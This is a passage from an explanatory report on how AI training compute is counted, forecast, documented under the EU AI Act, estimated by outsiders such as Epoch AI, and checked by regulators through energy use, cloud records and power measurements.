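The counter also covers only the training done by the program itself, so it omits the compute another model used to generate data beforehand. The total continues from its saved value when engineers resume a run from a full checkpoint, but restarts from zero when they load only the weights to begin a new stage. The last value of total_flos may therefore cover the whole project or just its final stage.

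Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, used the total_flos counter to estimate that about 25 training runs took about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The runs fine-tuned models to read drawings of molecules. Most of the runs they describe trained adapters on frozen models, so the counter may have overstated the arithmetic in the frozen layers by half. It also omits attention, which lowers the total.

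They had more trouble with the hardware records. The surviving timing logs cover about 318 hours, but some early runs had no timings, so they estimate the full total at 370 to 410 hours. They don't report utilisation, since that would require a verified number of chips. Their batch sizes suggest that the main runs each used a single chip, because 10,000 updates of 16 examples make 160,000 examples, which matches the 0.32 epochs they report for a dataset of about 496,000. But this is an inference, and a line in a scheduler log would have shown the actual number of chips.

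Verl, a library for reinforcement learning, has a more detailed counter that estimates the operations in a training update and divides them by the time taken, so that engineers can compare the resulting speed with the chip's peak. Zhang and colleagues needed a total, so they removed the division by time from the code. Anyone who copied the original output into a report would be reporting a speed instead of a total.

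The modified counter still covered only the updates. Zhang and colleagues added the student's and teacher's other forward passes by hand, counting each as a third of the compute of an update of the same model. Updates made up about half of the total when student and teacher each had 8 billion parameters, and about 31 per cent when a student with 1.7 billion parameters had the same teacher. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as a consistent way to compare training methods rather than an exact measurement of what the chips executed.

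Both counters are useful if an engineer who knows the training set-up can say what they cover. The report should then include the counter's name and version, any changes to its code, and any operations added separately.

### Notification before the run ends

A developer can't wait for the final logs before it considers whether to notify the European Commission. The two-week notification period starts when the model reaches 10^25 FLOP or when it "becomes known" that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission reasons that companies reserve chips well in advance and can therefore estimate the likely total. It asks developers to monitor expected compute during training, as well as compute already used.

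This makes the forecast an engineering task. Suppose a developer plans to use 8,000 H100 chips for 40 days and expects a utilisation of 35 per cent, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Once training starts, the engineers measure 38 per cent. If the run is to end after a fixed number of tokens, it will finish about three days early and the total won't change. If they keep the chips busy for the full 40 days, the model will process more tokens and the total will reach 1.04 × 10^25. If they choose the full 40 days on day 10, the notification is due by day 24, although the model won't cross the threshold until day 39. A compliance manager who sees only the original plan won't know about the change.

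Erben and colleagues studied when a developer can be expected to know the total training compute. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has only a rough idea of the model's size. Small test runs in the last two to six weeks make the estimate more reliable, and the developer commits its chips and final settings between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They consider this last point the best time to notify the Commission, but elsewhere they suggest three to four weeks before training. The dates are approximate because companies reveal little about their planning. Erben and colleagues also propose further submissions after training and when the model is final, which the Commission's guidelines don't require.

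If a developer wants to argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, the Commission strongly advises it to include technical details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, and the expected context length. The developer must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

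### What a 30 per cent margin allows

The Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that, in their best judgement, the true value is within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, including the 8.75 × 10^24 in the ledger.

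The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer also can't pick the lowest figure in the range, because the estimate has to reflect the developer's best judgement. A developer with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 therefore has a strong reason to replace its assumptions with measurements as soon as it can.

An error in the utilisation figure alone can use up the whole margin. If a manager assumes 30 per cent and the chips achieve 40 per cent, the true total is a third higher than the estimate. The engineers have the exact token count and the correct number of active parameters, which usually remove most of this uncertainty.

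### What the developer has to keep on file

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers must prepare technical documentation for each general-purpose model they put on the EU market, even if the model is far below the systemic-risk threshold. They must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, it must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

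The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns this list into a Model Documentation Form. The form has entries for training time, the amount of computation, and how the developer measured or estimated that amount. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if the model poses systemic risk, so they still need a compute estimate to know whether the exemption applies.

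The Commission's guidelines add that developers should document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty in the result. Erben and colleagues suggest a fuller file, with the cluster specifications for each stage, measured utilisation rates, the training duration, and the model's total and active parameter counts. For the operation-counting method, they would like a formula for each stage, linked to the documents that contain its inputs. They would accept averages for the cluster and don't expect a regulator to read a separate log for each of 100,000 chips. An engineer has to calculate those averages, because each period must be weighted by its chip time.

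### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that companies keep such records all the time, instead of assembling them for each model. The paper calls for AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by moving chips to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. Competitors and the public would need a way to check that this was happening, so each company would log everything that runs on its chips, publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and have an independent auditor verify it.

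Each entry in the log would contain the type of work, the person or account responsible, the type of chip, the period and the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Entries for research jobs would also link to the code and datasets. Entries for models in use would include the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable.

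GPU-hours suit this purpose because the question is how a company divides its chips among different uses. A scheduler can record hours the same way for training, customer service and testing, without anyone needing to know each model's design. Dean and Larsen also want to report idle chips, which take up capacity but perform no operations. A FLOP count would leave these chips out, and it would understate the share of the company's hardware used by inefficient work such as generating rollouts.

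The same choice means that the log wouldn't give a model's training compute directly. One sample entry in the proposal is a research job of 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. With a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, that comes to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 3.5 × 10^23 at 40 per cent. Converting the hours to H100 equivalents wouldn't help, because the conversion adjusts for the type of chip, not for how well a particular job used it. The categories also differ. The proposal counts experiments that improve AI methods as capabilities work, while the Commission leaves out exploratory research that only people learn from.

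But a log like this would solve much of the problem of fragmented training. It would record the hours, chip types and datasets for every stage, including the early runs whose timings tend to get lost, and which generated text later became training data. If each training entry also included the starting and final checkpoints, the tokens processed and the measured utilisation, the company could calculate the total FLOP for any of its models from the same database.

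## How close can outsiders get without those inputs?

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, so they start from whatever it has published and fill the gaps with assumptions. If the company has described the model and its training in full, their estimate may come within a third of the true total. If it has published almost nothing, they can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Epoch AI's procedure

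If a developer has reported a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. Otherwise it looks for hardware details or a description of the model and its data, and counts operations if the description is complete enough. It uses benchmark results (scores on standard tests) when it has little other information.

An estimator can often fill gaps in the hardware details from context. A Google model probably ran on the generation of Google's own TPU chips current that year, and developers before 2019 typically trained with 32-bit numbers. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of time on V100 chips but no number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

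(2,500 × 86,400) × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50 per cent, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22.

For the original transformer, a translation model that Google researchers published in 2017, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer. It gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass, triples that to include the backward pass, and multiplies by 300,000 updates of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. But the calculation assumes that each attention head (one of 16 parallel parts of an attention layer) reads only 64 of the 1,024 numbers that represent a token, when it reads all of them. Correcting this raises the total by a third, to about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. When Epoch AI checked its parameter count against the published 213 million, the two matched only because it had also counted three vocabulary tables,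 although the model uses a single shared table.

To infer compute from benchmarks, Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. Suppose models trained with 10^24 FLOP typically score 50 per cent on a test, and models trained with 10^25 score 70 per cent. The estimate for a model that scores 60 per cent would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, checks that the results stay reasonable when it leaves some scores out, and considers anything it knows about the developer's chips.

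Estimating compute from a curve fitted to benchmark scores assumes that the undisclosed model gained as much from each operation as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with better training methods gets a higher score from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute its models used. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing similar models. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models trained about as efficiently as Llama 3, or more so. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

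### How wrong the estimates may be

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time:

| Grade | Range | For an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | The number format is missing too |
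| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Chips and training time are mostly guesses |

GPT-4 has the lowest confidence grade because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports to estimate its hardware and training time. Each model gets a single grade for compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so a model with a well-documented compute figure can still get a low grade if its parameter count is a guess.

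Even a confident estimate, the top grade, has a far wider range than the European Commission's 30 per cent margin. A confident estimate has to be at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to lie above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a speculative one has to be at least 3.1 × 10^26. Many models fall between the threshold and these figures. For those models, an outside estimate can justify asking the developer but can't establish whether the model exceeds the threshold.

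Outsiders can sometimes rank two models by training compute more easily than they can estimate the compute for either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5, although the exact figures for both are uncertain. For GPT-5, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Assuming that each new version takes more compute than the last would have given the wrong order.

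### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. He said the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that people outside the company generally overestimate the figure.

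McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how Anthropic counted. As backslashN reports, a follow-up post made clear that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

"Most" doesn't specify which models, and "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. Anthropic may or may not have included private synthetic data, discarded branches or the training of teacher models. In the invented project described earlier, including such items more than tripled the total, so a model just under 10^26 by a narrow count could be well over it by a broad one.

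Outsiders can't work out the missing totals from the pre-training results that Kaplan published the same day. Those results show how prediction error fell over time, but better training methods also reduce error, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from extra compute.

The statement is still better evidence than an outside guess, because Anthropic has the logs. It also supports a policy the company favours. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. But Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. It also accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing information that the leading companies usually keep secret.

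### What outsiders had assumed

Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was about one-hundredth of the level associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that level at roughly 10^27 FLOP, but names no models and gives no source for the figure.

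An extrapolation could easily produce such a number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. In its main scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run used 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, the largest by December 2026 would use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

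Sacks and McCandlish could both be right if "leading models" means only the few largest. Anthropic's most powerful models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and McCandlish said nothing about other companies' models. But if 10^27 is meant as a typical figure for frontier models, it is more than ten times too high for some of Anthropic's.

Epoch AI also used its trend to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a slower scenario and 80 in a faster one. McCandlish's statement can't show which count is closest, because it covers one company and includes no model names. But the projection depends on how many models come close to the largest run in compute, so Anthropic's reliance on smaller runs is a reason to lean towards the lower counts.

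A company's spending is an even weaker guide. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the $5 per B200 chip-hour implied by Thomson Reuters' costs, and with 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $150 million, or 1.5 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest could have gone on customers' requests, experiments or other models, and the total doesn't show how the company divided it.

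### Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4.x

Vladimir Nesov had previously guessed that pre-training Claude Opus 4.x models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN's post, Nesov used the disclosure to lower that guess to about a quarter as much.

Anthropic publishes neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. Outsiders often tie the two together by assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla results. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then D = r × N, and the 6ND rule becomes:

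training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

Nesov's earlier guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

6 × 120 × (650 × 10^9)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 60 × (450 × 10^9)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Halving the tokens per parameter halves the total. The cut from 650 to 450 billion parameters is only 31 per cent, but it more than halves the total again, because fewer parameters also mean fewer tokens. Neither change alone is enough to satisfy Anthropic's limit:

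| Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 650 billion | 60 | 39 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 450 billion | 120 | 54 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Because this kind of estimate squares the parameter count, it is very sensitive to errors in that count. A guess of twice the true count gives four times the true compute. To get within 30 per cent of the total, an outsider would need to know the parameter count to within about 14 per cent, even if they had the exact number of tokens per parameter. If the total number of tokens is known separately, a 14 per cent error in parameters causes only a 14 per cent error in compute.

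Nesov inferred the number of parameters partly from the model's price. A larger model takes more chip time per answer, so the price and a plausible profit margin limit its size. The limit also depends on how much of their capacity the chips use when serving customers. Nesov had assumed 60 to 70 per cent but now suggests about 40 per cent, which means that the same price pays for a smaller model.

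The revision also changes the assumed hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips working with 8-bit numbers to 25,000 working with 16-bit numbers. With half the chips, each at half the peak speed, the new setup performs a quarter as many operations in the same time. At 40 per cent utilisation, the first guess implies a run of about 88 days and the second about 85, both believable. But the agreement between the chip and parameter figures adds little confidence, because Nesov adjusted both to fit the same disclosure.

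Other combinations fit just as well. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 150 tokens per parameter would take 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. Anthropic's limit covers all training, whereas Nesov's 7.3 × 10^25 covers only pre-training. That estimate leaves room for 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of later training, or 37 per cent of the pre-training figure. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, each could have taken at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60 tokens per parameter, that would limit the model to about 370 billion active parameters.

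The limit may not apply to Opus 4.x. Nesov thinks it probably covers versions 4.5 to 4.8, and that the larger Fable and Mythos models took more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic continued pre-training some models after their first version, which would raise the number of tokens per parameter over time. If so, a single ratio for the whole family would be wrong for at least some models.

By Epoch AI's standards, a fourfold error is unremarkable for a model whose size, data and hardware are all secret. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP has a range of about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27, which easily includes the new figure. But the old and new guesses fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. The correction also lowered Nesov's forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

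### Checking a declared figure

A regulator is in a better position than a forum commenter because it can demand information. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's hardware estimate with its operation count, and both with anything else it has disclosed. The more figures the developer provides, the harder it is to under-report the total without contradicting itself.

They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance is generous. If a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer declared 8 × 10^24, an accurate check would find a gap of less than a factor of four, which wouldn't count as evidence. Nor does a gap above ten prove dishonesty. For the continued pre-training of Thomson-1.0-Large, the published figure is twelve times the operation count, probably because of a misunderstanding about utilisation. A smaller gap should be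 enough for the regulator to ask for the inputs, and it should see them before making any accusation.

Energy use provides another check, since EU rules require developers to document it. It can be converted into chip time using Epoch AI's formula for power draw, which multiplies an H100's rated 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building needs, giving about 1,380 watts per chip. A reported 30 gigawatt-hours would correspond to about 22 million chip-hours, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

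If the same developer had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its chips would have averaged about 10 per cent utilisation. That is low but possible, since Beam averaged about 13 per cent over its whole pre-training period. The regulator would then know to ask about interruptions, reinforcement learning and other work included in the energy figure. The calculation assumes that chips draw their full rated power. If they draw less, 30 gigawatt-hours provides more chip time than calculated.

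All these figures come from the developer, so a company that falsified them consistently would go undetected. Erben and colleagues therefore also consider cloud companies, which rent chips to many developers and keep records for billing and maintenance. A customer who uses tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. Applying the hardware method to the whole rental gives an upper limit on the run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

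This would work better for some developers than for others. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the second set of records isn't independent. Others use several providers, each of which sees only part of the training. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to obtain many of the records. As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof.

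### Measuring a run from its power use

An inspector could measure the chips directly instead of relying on paperwork. Two small experiments in 2026 tested whether someone without access to the code or data could determine the number of operations in a training run from readings of power and other hardware activity.

The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia graphics processor. A script trained transformers of various shapes on random tokens, which require the same arithmetic as real text, and PyTorch's counter supplied the true number of operations. The estimator used this formula:

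operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The experimenter found the formula's energy figures by fitting it to runs with known totals, then tested it on other runs. The analysis included the 21 of 26 model configurations that kept the processor busy at least 80 per cent of the time. Each of 200 random splits used 14 configurations for fitting and seven for testing. The average error was 4.5 per cent, with almost no bias towards high or low estimates, but 59 per cent of the splits included at least one test run with an error above 10 per cent.

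The second experiment moved to two linked V100s, a type of chip that companies once used to train leading models. It covered 88 configurations, with ten runs of each, and added a reading for the data that passed between the chips. The experimenter fitted each estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, again with 200 random splits:

| Estimator | Median error on ordinary training runs |
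|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the readings | 10.4% |

The formula worked better with power alone than with all three readings. If that holds on larger systems, an inspector might get a useful estimate from ordinary power meters without reading the chips' internal counters. The neural network did best, perhaps because it could capture relationships that a simple sum of energy use misses.

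These median errors are well inside the Commission's 30 per cent margin, and far smaller than those of an outsider who has to guess the size of a model. But half the errors were larger, and the full three-reading formula was wrong by more than 20 per cent for many configurations. The experiments also used two old chips, which differ greatly from a cluster of tens of thousands of new ones. The V100 tests used only 16-bit numbers and the Jetson tests only 32-bit ones. An inspector would have to repeat the fitting for each type of chip and probably each number format. Neither experiment covered rollout generation, in which chips use much of their energy to read weights from memory.

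A power reading also includes work that a developer may leave out of its declared total, such as activation recomputation, steps repeated after a failure and discarded branches. To compare the two figures, the inspector would still need the developer's records of what the chips were doing.
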